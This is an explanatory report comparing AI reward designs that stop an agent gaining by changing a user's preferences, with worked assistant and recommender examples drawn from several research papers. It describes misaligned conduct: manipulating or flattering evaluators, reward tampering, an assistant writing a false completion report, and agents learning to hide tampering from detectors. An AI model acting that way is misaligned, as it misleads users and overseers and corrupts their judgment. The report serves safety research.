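The method does not reward the agent for keeping a person as she is. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between having no incentive to change someone's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

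Someone has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. That decision also determines how much less useful the design makes the agent. A tutoring program, for instance, succeeds by changing what a student believes about chemistry. If its designer marks all the student's beliefs as delicate, the program gets no more reward for a good lesson than for a bad one. The designer would have to mark the student's opinion of the tutor as delicate but not her knowledge of chemistry, and the two may be hard to separate.

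### The return with the person held at a default

Medical researchers ask similar questions about drugs. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that affects survival directly but also causes pneumonia and severe headaches. A doctor may want to know how AZT would affect survival if it had no side effects. This effect is the difference between survival with and without the drug if pneumonia and headaches stayed at the levels they would have without it.

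The path-specific objective treats the agent's action like the drug and its influence on the person like a side effect. Let a be an action the agent is considering and ā a default action. Write Z_a for the values the delicate state would take over time if the agent chose a, and Z_ā for the values it would take under the default. An ordinary agent maximizes

E[U(a, Z_a)],

where U is the total reward. The path-specific agent maximizes

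E[U(a, Z_ā)].

This is the expected return when the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as if it had taken ā. The formal definition also subtracts the expected return of the default action, but that amount is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. To predict the rest of the episode, the agent assumes it will follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

Both parts of the calculation start from the agent's present situation and use the same chance events. This solves the problem with the coin. If the coin has landed heads, somebody will press the button under the default action too, so the agent makes a paperclip. The objective therefore lets the agent use what it learns about a person's future preferences but gives it no credit for changing them.

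In the causal diagram, the calculation removes two kinds of arrow from the present step t onwards:

A_t → Z_{t+1}

S_t → Z_{t+1}

The arrow from the action A_t represents direct influence, such as flattery. The arrow from the robust state S_t represents influence through circumstances. For example, an assistant might fill its user's calendar until she is too tired to be critical. If the designer removed only the arrow for direct influence, the agent could still gain by the route

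action → calendar → standards → rating.

All the other arrows stay. The delicate state still affects the reward and the rest of the world, so the agent still has to take the person's preferences into account.

Once both kinds of arrow are gone, no directed path leads from the agent's decision to Z. By Everitt and colleagues' theorem in *Agent Incentives*, the agent then has no control incentive over Z. The objective already contains the substitution used to test for such an incentive, so the agent's real effect on Z cannot add to its score.

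The arrows are missing only from the model the agent uses to calculate its score, so its actions may still change the person in the real world.

Removing the arrows also covers a case that a frozen preference model misses, where the assistant makes its user anxious so that she files her tax return early. If the designer includes her anxiety in the delicate state, the calculation predicts her behaviour from the anxiety she would have had under the default, so the assistant gains nothing by making her anxious. But the designer has to think of anxiety in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into the separate variables a diagram needs.

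### Three ways to set the default

The designer still has to work out what Z would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if the agent followed a trusted default policy | A simulation of the whole system under that policy |
| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually develops |
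| Fixed value | A recorded value, such as its present one | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

Suppose an assistant plans a year of music for a user whose taste is delicate. With a fixed value, it plans the whole year for the taste she has today. With a state baseline, it might use statistics on how listeners' tastes usually change as they age. With a policy baseline, it simulates what her taste would become if, say, a human editor chose her music.

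Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful approximations. All three remove the control incentive even when they predict the delicate state badly, because none of them lets the agent's action affect the prediction. A poor prediction makes the agent less useful. If the user's taste changes a great deal over the year for reasons other than the agent's actions, an agent with a fixed value will have planned for tastes the user no longer has. A badly chosen default policy causes a different problem. If the default were an existing service that tries hard to addict listeners, the agent would plan for a user who is already addicted.

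The baseline must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive will return. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, or the usual proofs that training will settle on a good policy will no longer apply. Taylor's rule depends on that policy because B comes from the agent's own usual behavior, so the agent in the paperclip game could only settle on a random mixture.

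Every baseline also requires some way to observe the delicate state, which is easy for an object's position but hard for a belief. If the agent cannot observe part of the state, a designer who knows that part can still compute the objective during training.

Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot reveal the value of the objective. Suppose the assistant reorganizes its user's calendar. To score this, the designer has to know how well the new calendar would work for a user whose standards had developed under the old one. An experiment can give the user either calendar, but it can't make the new one affect her work while the old one affects her standards. Avin and colleagues prove that, in models without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is unidentifiable from experiments if and only if some variable affected by the action has both a permitted and a blocked route to the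 outcome. The calendar is such a variable. With a single time step there is no such intermediate variable, so the designer can measure the standards that the default action leaves and then measure how the new action works for users with those standards. For longer periods, a programmer can use a simulator to run the default action first and record Z at every step. The programmer then restarts with the same random numbers, takes the new action, and overwrites Z with the recorded values. Outside a simulator, the designer needs additional assumptions that experiments cannot check.

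### Barging past a person

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on a small problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
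|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | — |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and the baseline fixes it at "on the path". This agent calculates as if the person would still be on the path after being barged, so it expects no reward from the short way. It takes the long way and earns 1.

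The researchers also scored the agents with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which the agents never saw in training. They included a path-specific agent that had a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step.

| Agent | Actual return | Path-specific return | Return with a penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | — | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, errs 10% of the time | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

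The path-specific agent earns one-tenth of the reward the ordinary agent gets. Farquhar and colleagues intend this, because they assume that the reward function leaves out something people care about. In this problem a designer could simply have added the missing penalty to the reward function, but nobody knows what penalty to write for effects on a person's beliefs.

The agent that errs sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then sees that the short way is open and takes it, which raises its actual return above 1. The penalty lowers its average from 1.43 to 0.9, which at 11 points per push means about one push every 20 episodes. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would score lower with or without the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues count it as an advantage that the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state that it did not set out to cause.

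But the objective gives the agent no incentive to help the person out of the river or to take care near the water. Suppose it had a fourth option, to run along a narrow bank for a reward of 2, knocking the person into the river on the way. The path-specific agent would run. The reward of 2 doesn't depend on where the person ends up, so fixing the person's position on the path leaves it unchanged.

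The agent could even be certain that the person would fall. Ward and colleagues point out that the law distinguishes direct intent, which covers outcomes a person wants, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Their definition of intention covers only direct intent. It has the same graphical test as the control incentive, so a path-specific agent has no direct intent to influence the delicate state, but it may still knowingly harm that state.

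### A simulated news service

The other experiment used a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built to study recommendation systems. Such a system can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting what users will click, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. When the system shows a user an article, her type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in that type of article. That interest then rises by 0.003, and the program rescales all the user type's interests to keep their overall size the same. These rules crudely model two effects psychologists have studied: people return to sources they like, and repeated exposure makes a claim seem more believable.

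The recommender is a small neural network that learns from each click. Each update depends only on the current prediction, so it does not train the network to make users more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate recommenders replace the least accurate ones. A recommender is therefore more likely to be kept if its earlier choices made its users more predictable.

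With this selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more in total. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The designers had changed only how they trained the system, not what they measured, and this was enough to expose the networks to an incentive that had previously had no effect on them.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. They first tried it on a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner meant to maximize only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, but population-based training often produced learners that did. With context swapping,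 the extra point went to whichever learner entered that copy next, and cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection.

Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The 20 copies start with the same users but become different as different recommenders influence them, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when they did not use selection, and made no significant difference to how much users changed when they did.

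Farquhar and colleagues added path-specific objectives to the same simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a news service may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people are interested in. They changed the score that decides which recommenders survive so that it measured accuracy on users with the interests given by a baseline, rather than on users as they had become.

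The fixed value was the interests that users had at the start. The policy baseline was a simulation of what those interests would have become under random recommendations. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

The researchers trained for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did the change in loyalty, which they had not tried to prevent. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

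They also tested context swapping. It reduced drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but later it made them more accurate, and in the end drift increased. Farquhar and colleagues note that each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

The result is encouraging because the path-specific score reduced drift without making the recommendations noticeably worse. But the program that calculated what users would have been like under the baseline had an exact model of them, because it used the same rules that governed the simulated users. Designers of a real service lack such a model.

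### Drift without an incentive

Even random recommendations changed users' interests. A random recommender does not learn or optimize for anything, so this drift came entirely from the rule that people become more interested in whatever they see.

The same rule explains why good recommendations cause more drift. A hypothetical user with an equal interest in all ten types of article would score 0.32 for each on the simulation's scale. If the service shows her ten articles of each type, her interests barely change. If it shows her 100 articles about sport, her interest in sport rises to about 0.56 and her interest in each other type falls to about 0.28. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which narrows their interests as a side effect. Random recommendations gradually even out uneven interests, because they show every topic equally often.

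Users' interests in this simulation are therefore not stable. The path-specific score removed the advantage that recommenders gained by making users more predictable, and drift fell. It could not remove the drift that follows from accurate recommendations, because the designers wanted to keep the incentive to recommend accurately. Any harm from that drift would remain even if recommenders had no incentive to cause it.

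The news-service experiment measures how far users' interests moved, but not whether the change was harmful. A user who develops a lasting interest in science reporting counts as having drifted just as much as one who comes to believe a conspiracy theory. In the ice-cream problem, the researchers could score their agents with a corrected reward. They offered no such score for the news service because they did not know which changes in users' interests would be desirable.

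One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm is enough to show that a delicate state is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues know of no comparable way to prove that a state is stable, and they regard stability as an empirical matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a reward program that runs in isolation, or for political opinions that already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in the articles that would radicalize him. A recommender with no incentive to change his views would still show him those articles, because he would click on them. This case is related to an objection that Armstrong and Gorman raised in 2021.

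## The four designs applied to one assistant

Farquhar and colleagues present the path-specific objective as a general form of several earlier proposals. They argue that each proposal scores an action as if the person had stayed in some default condition, and that the proposals differ in the baseline that sets it. If this is right, choosing a design largely means choosing a baseline. Their description fits frozen preferences and counterfactual reward closely and decoupled approval loosely. It also fits the counterfactual oracle, which they do not list.

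### One formula, several baselines

A path-specific agent maximizes E[U(a, Z_ā)], the expected return from action a when the delicate state Z develops as it would under a default action ā. Farquhar and colleagues note that the formula gives ordinary reinforcement learning if Z instead takes the values that the agent's own behaviour produces. So all the protection comes from the baseline, the values Z would take under ā.

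For evaluation by current preferences, the delicate state is the reward function, and the baseline is fixed at the current function. The match is exact only if the reward function is private. Otherwise the two designs can disagree, as they do about the assistant that makes its user anxious so that she files her tax return early.

The match also holds only for the TI-ignoring version of the design, which behaves like a path-specific agent with a fixed baseline. A TI-considering agent can still gain by protecting its present reward function, whereas a path-specific objective removes that incentive.

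Counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline, with the safe policy as the default. In Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering, the agent predicts the consequences of a plan and infers from them what the user probably wants. It then simulates the corrections she would have made if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start, and scores the plan by the resulting reward functions.

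Farquhar and colleagues instead start their baseline at the present moment. Suppose the assistant unintentionally changed its user's standards last week. A baseline that starts today includes the new standards, whereas counterfactual reward still uses the standards she would have had without that change. But counterfactual reward also discards anything she learned from the assistant's good work last week. An earlier baseline therefore protects better against past tampering but discards more of what the user has legitimately learned.

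Decoupled approval fits less well. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a policy baseline whose default is a fresh draw from the agent's own current policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses the agent's own policy, so the fresh draw provides all the protection. The design does not use a model to estimate what the person would have thought under a default. She has experienced the action the agent took, and the design only changes which of her judgments the agent learns from.

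Uesato and colleagues also warn against inferring an objective from a training procedure. Decoupled Q-learning converged to different behaviour with and without the importance-sampling correction, although the kind of feedback was the same. They therefore study the procedure directly, asking whether each update raises approval on average and which policy training finally reaches, neither of which can be determined from a formula for an objective.

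The loose fit also helps explain how decoupled approval fails, because its baseline changes as the agent learns. When persuasion raises only the user's approval of persuasion, the expected score for persuading is 3 + 5p, where p is the probability that the current policy persuades. An agent that persuades often is in effect using an already persuaded user as its baseline. If the baseline were a trusted outside policy, the score would stay at 3.

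*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) had already represented the counterfactual oracle in the same notation, using a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it. The later paper on reward tampering uses the same kind of diagram for counterfactual reward. In path-specific terms, the delicate state is whatever readers think and do after seeing the answer, and the default action is to give no answer.

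The oracle obtains the default differently. Erasure actually prevents people from reading the answer, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't read it. Experiments cannot measure most path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, but the oracle avoids this problem because an erased answer can affect the reward only by going straight to the scoring program. A flight-booking assistant's actions affect its reward less directly, because its bookings affect the user's day, which in turn affects her opinion of the assistant.

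Other researchers have grouped the designs differently. Uesato and colleagues see decoupling as the common idea. An oracle never learns from an answer that a supervisor has read. An agent that plans by simulating outcomes with a learned world model and a learned reward function cannot tamper with that reward function from inside the simulation. Everitt and colleagues find two techniques in the designs they cover. One is to evaluate future outcomes using the current version of something the agent might change, which can make the agent contradict itself over time. The other is to use a quantity the agent cannot influence, which is harder to specify and takes more computation.

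Grouping the proposals by baseline exposes a shared weakness. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier proposals also need the delicate state to be stable, an assumption their designers had not acknowledged.

### Engaging wins under ideal conditions

None of these papers applies all four designs to a common case, so the scores and choices for the invented assistant are this report's own. As before, the user rates Plain 6, Persuade 3 and Engaging 7 by her present standards. Persuade raises her later ratings by 5, and Engaging raises them by 0.5.

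Suppose each design has everything it needs. An accurate frozen model of the user's standards scores the options 6, 3 and 7, and the assistant picks Engaging.

For the oracle, suppose each reply is a document that a program can grade as accurately as the user could. With a 1% chance of erasure, the expected rewards are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.07, which put the options in the right order. The user reads the other 99% of replies, and each Engaging reply still makes her a little more generous.

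Under decoupled approval, suppose the policy starts by choosing each option a third of the time. The action taken then adds an average of about 1.8 points to whatever rating she gives next. When she is asked about the three options, her ratings average 7.8, 4.8 and 8.8. As training makes Engaging more common, the added amount falls towards 0.5, but the gaps between the options' average ratings stay the same.

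If her standards are marked as delicate and Plain is the default, a path-specific agent also scores the options 6, 3 and 7. So all four designs lead to Engaging, and none deducts anything for the half-point shift.

This differs from penalizing every change in the user. If the designer subtracted more than 2 points for each point of shift, Engaging would score less than 6 and the assistant would choose Plain. The user's standards would stay the same, but she would get worse work.

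Small shifts could still add up. If every Engaging reply made the user half a point more generous, ten replies would move her as far as one act of persuasion. The assistant would gain nothing from this under any of the four designs, but would also have no reason to stop.

### A report that looks better than the work

The assistant also has an option called Fake report, in which it does almost none of the work and writes a report saying that everything is finished. The work's true quality is 1, but a user who relies on the report would rate it 9. She still applies the right standards, but to false information. An assistant that maximizes ratings chooses Fake report.

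With a frozen preference model, the assistant's choice depends on what the model scores. If it scores the predicted state of the work, Fake report gets 1 and the assistant chooses Engaging. If it scores the report as the user would see it, Fake report gets 9 and the assistant chooses it, even though the preferences are frozen.

The oracle has the same problem with its scoring program. A program that runs the finished work and measures the result gives Fake report a 1, while one that only reads the report gives it a 9. Erasure removes the human reader, who might have been fooled, but the scoring program may be easier to fool.

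Under decoupled approval, the evaluator's rating depends on how the designer describes the query to her. She gives it a 1 if she reads that the assistant would "claim to have finished without doing the work", but a 9 if she sees only the report it would have written. Drawing the query independently does not help, because her mistake is about the query itself. Even if the policy rarely produces fake reports, a single query about one is enough to earn a 9. The design's assumption that her approval is accurate fails here.

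For a path-specific agent, marking the user's standards as delicate is not enough, because the false report changes her beliefs about the work. Suppose the designer marks those beliefs as delicate too, with Plain as the default. The calculation then treats her as believing that the quality is 6, whatever the assistant does, so all four options score 6. The assistant now gains nothing by faking the report or by doing the work. To restore the incentive to do the work, the designer needs a measure of quality that affects the reward without depending on her beliefs.

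So all four designs reject the fake report only if whatever scores the work has accurate information about it. The history-based and belief-based rewards described by Everitt and colleagues could supply that information, because the assistant's beliefs and the record of its actions would both show that it never did the work.

### A budget cut that happens anyway

In another version, the user will learn tomorrow, whatever the assistant does, that her employer has cut her travel budget. The assistant has seen the memo and must make a booking today that nobody can change. Option A is an expensive hotel that she would rate 8 today and 2 tomorrow. Option B is a cheap one that she would rate 5 today and 9 tomorrow. The assistant does not cause her change of mind, so a useful assistant would choose B.

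An assistant that uses her current preferences chooses A, which scores 8 against 5. It will adopt her new preferences tomorrow, but by then it will have made the wrong booking, which loses 7 points by the ratings she will give from then on. A TI-considering agent makes the same mistake because it also scores every future by today's preferences.

Whether the assistant makes this mistake depends on what counts as a preference. The user may always have wanted the best hotel she could afford. If the frozen model includes that rule and takes her budget as an input, the memo changes a fact about the world but not her preferences. Option B then scores 9 and the assistant chooses it. A designer can avoid some such errors by freezing general preferences instead of ratings of particular options, although general preferences are harder to learn.

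The oracle chooses B if the scoring program waits until after the news. The user learns about the cut even when nobody reads the oracle's answer, so the oracle has to include the cut in its forecast. If the program compares the answer with her ratings today, the best answer is A. Counterfactual reward also leads to B, because she would have heard about the cut under the safe policy too.

Under decoupled approval, the choice depends on what the evaluator knows when she answers. If she has not heard about the cut, she approves of A. The assistant cannot use its knowledge of the memo to correct her, because it learns only from her approval of the present step. A competent evaluator would ask about the budget first, or the designer could collect her judgment a day later. If the bad news only worsened her mood and lowered all her ratings equally, the drop would cancel out.

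A path-specific agent may choose either option, depending on its baseline. If the baseline fixes her opinions at today's values, the agent chooses A. With a policy baseline, it simulates what she would think tomorrow if it did nothing unusual. That simulation includes the cut, so the agent chooses B. A state baseline based on how travellers' tastes usually change would not include this particular cut, so the agent would choose A.

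In this case, the designs differ in whether they follow changes in the user's opinion that the agent did not cause. A design that follows them has to predict her future opinion, and a wrong prediction could be worse than using her present one.

### An honest explanation

The assistant may also have a good reason to change the user's mind. Suppose she asks for a flight with a short connection. She rates it 7 and a later direct flight 4. The assistant knows the connection involves changing airports in less than an hour. If it told her, she would rate the connection 3 and the direct flight 9. It can book the connection without comment, or explain the problem and book the direct flight.

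Here an ordinary assistant does the right thing and explains, because explaining earns 9 and complying earns 7. But it explains for the same reason it would persuade, to get a higher rating from her later. In both cases, the causal diagram shows the same route from the action through the evaluator to the rating.

If the reward comes from a frozen model of how she rates flights now, the assistant complies, because complying scores 7 and not complying scores 4. If the model instead scores outcomes, such as whether she reaches her meeting, the assistant can predict that she would miss the connection, and book her on the direct flight. It earns the same reward whether or not it tells her why, because telling her does not change the outcome.

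The oracle can give the right answer to a factual question, such as which flight will get the user there by nine. After an erasure, a program scores the answer by waiting to see when each flight arrives and when a passenger with that connection could get there. In an ordinary episode, the user reads the answer and may well change her mind, but this doesn't affect the oracle's reward. If the program instead compares the answer with the choice she would have made alone, the highest-scoring answer is the short connection, because the program is checking an uninformed opinion rather than a fact.

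Decoupled approval behaves less predictably. Suppose each query names only the flight, so that the evaluator knows about the airports only if the assistant has just explained. Let p be the probability that its current policy explains. On average, the two options score

direct flight with explanation: 4 + 5p

connection without comment: 7 − 4p.

They are equal at p = 1/3. Training makes explanations more common if the assistant explains more often than that, and rarer if it explains less often. Persuasion that raises only its own approval follows the same pattern. Training under decoupled approval does not distinguish an explanation that improves her judgment from a trick that corrupts it.

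If the query included the reason, the evaluator would learn about the airports and approve of the direct flight at any value of p. Letting queries change her mind exposed her to persuasion, but it also lets her learn relevant facts. The designer therefore needs an evaluator who can tell relevant facts from persuasion, or one who already knows the facts.

A path-specific agent complies if the designer marks all her opinions as delicate and uses a default in which nobody explains. Explaining scores 4, because the calculation leaves out everything she learns from the explanation. If the designer didn't mark her factual beliefs as delicate, explaining would score 9, but so would a fake report.

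The default policy could instead always disclose relevant facts. The calculation then scores both options by her informed opinion, and the direct flight wins by 9 to 3. But the assistant would score 9 for booking that flight even if it never told her about the airports, because the calculation uses the opinion she would have had if it had told her. If the designer wants the user to know why the assistant chose that flight, the reward has to count the explanation as part of the work.

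The fake report and the honest explanation both change what the user believes, so a rule based only on the route of influence treats them alike. To block the report and allow the explanation, a designer has to judge whether the assistant's statements are true and relevant, which none of the four designs does by itself.

### How the designs compare

The worked cases suggest what each design protects against and where it depends on outside help.

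| Design | Influence blocked | Influence left open | Information needed | Cost in usefulness | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by current preferences | Changing the standards that score future outcomes | False evidence; changing what the person does | A preference model and predictions of outcomes | Ignores later changes of mind until someone updates the model | The model is outdated or scores appearances |
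| Counterfactual oracle | Anything that works by having people read the answer | Fooling the scoring program; unplanned effects on readers | Outcomes that a program can check | Only answers questions, and withholds some answers | The program is easy to fool, or users ask again after an erasure |
| Decoupled approval | Changes that raise all ratings equally | Persuasion that favours itself; misleading queries | Accurate judgments of actions not taken | Needs many judgments and relies on the evaluator's foresight | The agent already persuades often, or the evaluator is misinformed |
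| Path-specific objective | Routes through the parts marked as delicate | Side effects; routes the designer missed | A causal diagram and a prediction for the baseline | Gives no credit for improving the protected parts | The designer marks the wrong parts, or ordinary behaviour harms them |

The entries for lost usefulness assume the design works as intended. A badly chosen baseline or an inaccurate preference model makes the assistant less useful still, even when the design removes the incentive to tamper.

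### Combining designs

Since the designs block different routes, a designer can use several at once. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function is compatible with any of their methods for protecting preferences. For the assistant, a frozen preference model could read the log of its work, which would block both Persuade and Fake report. Both parts are needed, because a frozen model that sees only the report can reward a false one, and a reward function that reads the log has no effect once the assistant has replaced it.

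A single agent can also treat different variables differently. One combination that Everitt and colleagues propose uses the current version of the learning process but a counterfactual value for the reward function. A path-specific agent could likewise use a fixed value for the program that records ratings, which should not change, and a policy baseline for the user's preferences, which may change. That assistant would respond to the budget cut but gain nothing by editing its own scores.

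Farquhar and colleagues present their method as a complement to research on learning better reward functions. A designer can learn a reward for the parts of the task that people know how to judge, such as whether a booking is valid, and use the path-specific calculation for the parts they do not want to rank, such as the user's political views. The calculation still needs a reward function and does not correct errors in it.

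Detection may work better alongside a design that removes the motive to tamper. The detector that failed in the room with movable blocks helped when the agent's rewards bypassed the blocks. It reduced tampering from 6% of episodes to 2%, while the average return fell slightly, from 14.8 to 14.4. That agent had no reason to look for a way around the detector, which mainly had to discourage accidental tampering. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each result comes from only two training runs.

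Uesato and colleagues also suggest testing agents before release and withholding any that tamper. But an agent may tamper openly early in training and later learn to hide it. The developers would then see the number of detected cases fall to zero and conclude that they had solved the problem.

Oracles and decoupled approval could work together. An evaluator judging a booking that nobody made could ask an oracle what would have happened if someone had made it. But to train the oracle on such questions, someone would sometimes have to make the booking and record the result. This would be affordable for a cheap restaurant reservation but not for a house purchase.

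Some features of the four designs cannot be combined. Decoupled approval trains the agent to look only one step ahead, while the path-specific objective is most useful when effects build up over many steps. Adding long-term planning to a decoupled agent restores its incentive to create opportunities for tampering. A single variable also cannot have both a fixed baseline and one that follows a simulated policy, so the designer has to decide whether the variable's natural changes should count.

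### Matching a design to the conditions

If the designer has a good simulator of the user, the better choice is either counterfactual reward or a path-specific objective with a policy baseline. Both can follow changes like the budget cut without rewarding the assistant for causing them. The simulator has to predict how the user would have changed without the assistant's influence, which is harder than predicting her next click. Without such a simulator, the designer can fall back on a fixed value.

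The oracle suits questions whose answers a program can easily check, such as forecasts of prices and arrival times, which can be compared with published figures. The check should be harder to fool than the user, and the question should still be worth asking if the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. For an assistant that mostly takes actions, the oracle can supply advice but cannot replace the rest of the system.

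Decoupled approval is a better choice when the evaluator is competent, particularly if each action is small enough for her to foresee its results. She should know what the assistant knows and judge a neutral description of the query. The designer should also start from a policy that rarely persuades.

Having a trusted preference model is a reason to choose evaluation by current preferences. This design suits tasks with settled standards, such as keeping a calendar free of conflicts, and it doesn't require simulating how the user might have changed without the assistant's influence. The model should score the results of the work instead of the assistant's account of them. It also needs regular updates at times the assistant does not control.

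An assistant may meet the conditions for different designs in different parts of its job. It could forecast arrival times as an oracle, choose hotels with a preference model that takes the budget as an input, and learn how to word its messages from decoupled approval. A designer who has only the ratings users give after reading a reply cannot use any of the four designs, because each needs a judgment or prediction from outside the conversation being rated.

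## Objections from preferences that change anyway, 2021 to 2024

A user's preferences keep changing under any of the four designs, partly because of what the assistant does. Between 2021 and 2024, critics argued that an agent with no incentive to change a person may still push her steadily in one direction. They also argued that a designer who picks a baseline is making a moral decision about which of the user's preferences should count.

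### A sword, a mace and a missing player

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, examined the recommender that is rewarded for the clicks its users would have made with their original opinions. They restated the problem using a mobile game, citing a patent for a program that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the stronger player won because of the item, and buys it.

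Suppose the designer wants to stop the program from gaining by changing how players rank the items. The program then predicts each player's purchases using the ranking they held before the match, but with everything else as it is after the match.

In the first version of the example, the program can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashy sword that is just as good but costs more. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful. The two swords are equal in the original ranking, so the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper one. The design works here because the program gains nothing by showing off the flashy sword.

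In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. Players handle a mace differently from a sword, so watching an expert swing one also teaches the player how to use it. The player's skill and ranking now change together. With invented prices of 2 for the longsword and 10 for the mace, the program's data look like this:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Amount spent |
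|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both weapons equal | 2 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace higher | 10 |
| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Mace | Both weapons equal | Never observed |

The design depends on the prediction in the last row, which describes a player who does not exist. Two explanations fit the data perfectly. If the program has learned that rankings determine purchases, it predicts 2 for this player and has no reason to show the mace. If it has learned that skill determines purchases, it predicts 10 and keeps showing the mace.

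Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem wherever the protected variable shares information with an unprotected one. A manipulative action affects both, and its effects on the unprotected variable will tend to correlate with high sales. An assistant's designer would face the same problem if flattery changed both a user's standards and her mood, but only her standards were treated as delicate.

More data might fill in the missing row, but the data would come only from unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then plan its treatment of every player around this artist. Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the counterfactual on a random future event instead, such as the counterfactual oracle's erasure event, because it carries no information about the agent's present decisions.

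### Side effect or disguised manipulation

One of the researchers who had defined the control incentive agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, without using it as a means to its reward, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. Everitt and colleagues added "instrumental" to the term in *Agent Incentives* to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researcher conceded that there might be subtleties.

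The reply and the rejoinder apply to different versions of the mace example. If players buy the mace because they have learned to use it, the program earns its reward by a permitted route, and the changed ranking is a side effect. But if the changed ranking causes the purchase and the program wrongly attributes the purchase to skill, the program is rewarded through the route the designer meant to block. The theorem about control incentives doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes a correct causal model. Farquhar and colleagues relate the objection to their stability condition, which deals with side effects but would not correct a wrong causal model.

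Commenting on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman defended the design as a partial remedy. In his example, an agent shows a user five links, one at a time, and the user leaves the site if he doesn't follow one. The user follows a link about cats half the time. He follows a first link about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading about pandas makes him follow every later panda link. On average, five panda links get 2 clicks and five cat links get 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. The design stops the agent from planning to change the user's mind to get more clicks, though reading about cats may still change his mind in some other way.

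Holtman also proposed repairing the mace example by protecting the player's skill as well as the ranking. But the program could still raise sales in other ways, such as choosing an opponent who steals everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. Each time the designer protects another variable, the program gets worse at raising sales by any method, good or bad. Holtman remarked that if the designer kept adding protections, it would eventually be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

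### Learning how preferences would have moved

A baseline that follows the user's natural changes in preference requires somebody to predict them. In the news-service experiment, the program that computed the baseline already contained the rules for how users' preferences changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn such rules from records of what users had seen and chosen.

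1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs probabilities for her next preferences.
2. An assumed rule converts those preferences into probabilities for her next choice. If u is her preferences and x an item, the rule makes her likelier to choose x the higher the product x·u, which also measures her engagement with it.
3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.
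4. To test a new recommender, the program lets it pick a list of items, simulates the user's choice, adds both to her history and repeats.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the second step is essential, and the results depend on choosing a reasonable rule.

The researchers then needed a definition of natural change. Ideally, they would define it as how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content and fully controlled how she changed. Since no such person exists, they used the preferences she would develop under random recommendations. They admit that this is an approximation and will flag some harmless changes as suspect.

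The penalized recommender maximizes the expected total, over all steps, of

x_t·u_t + x_t·u_0 + x_t·u_t^random,

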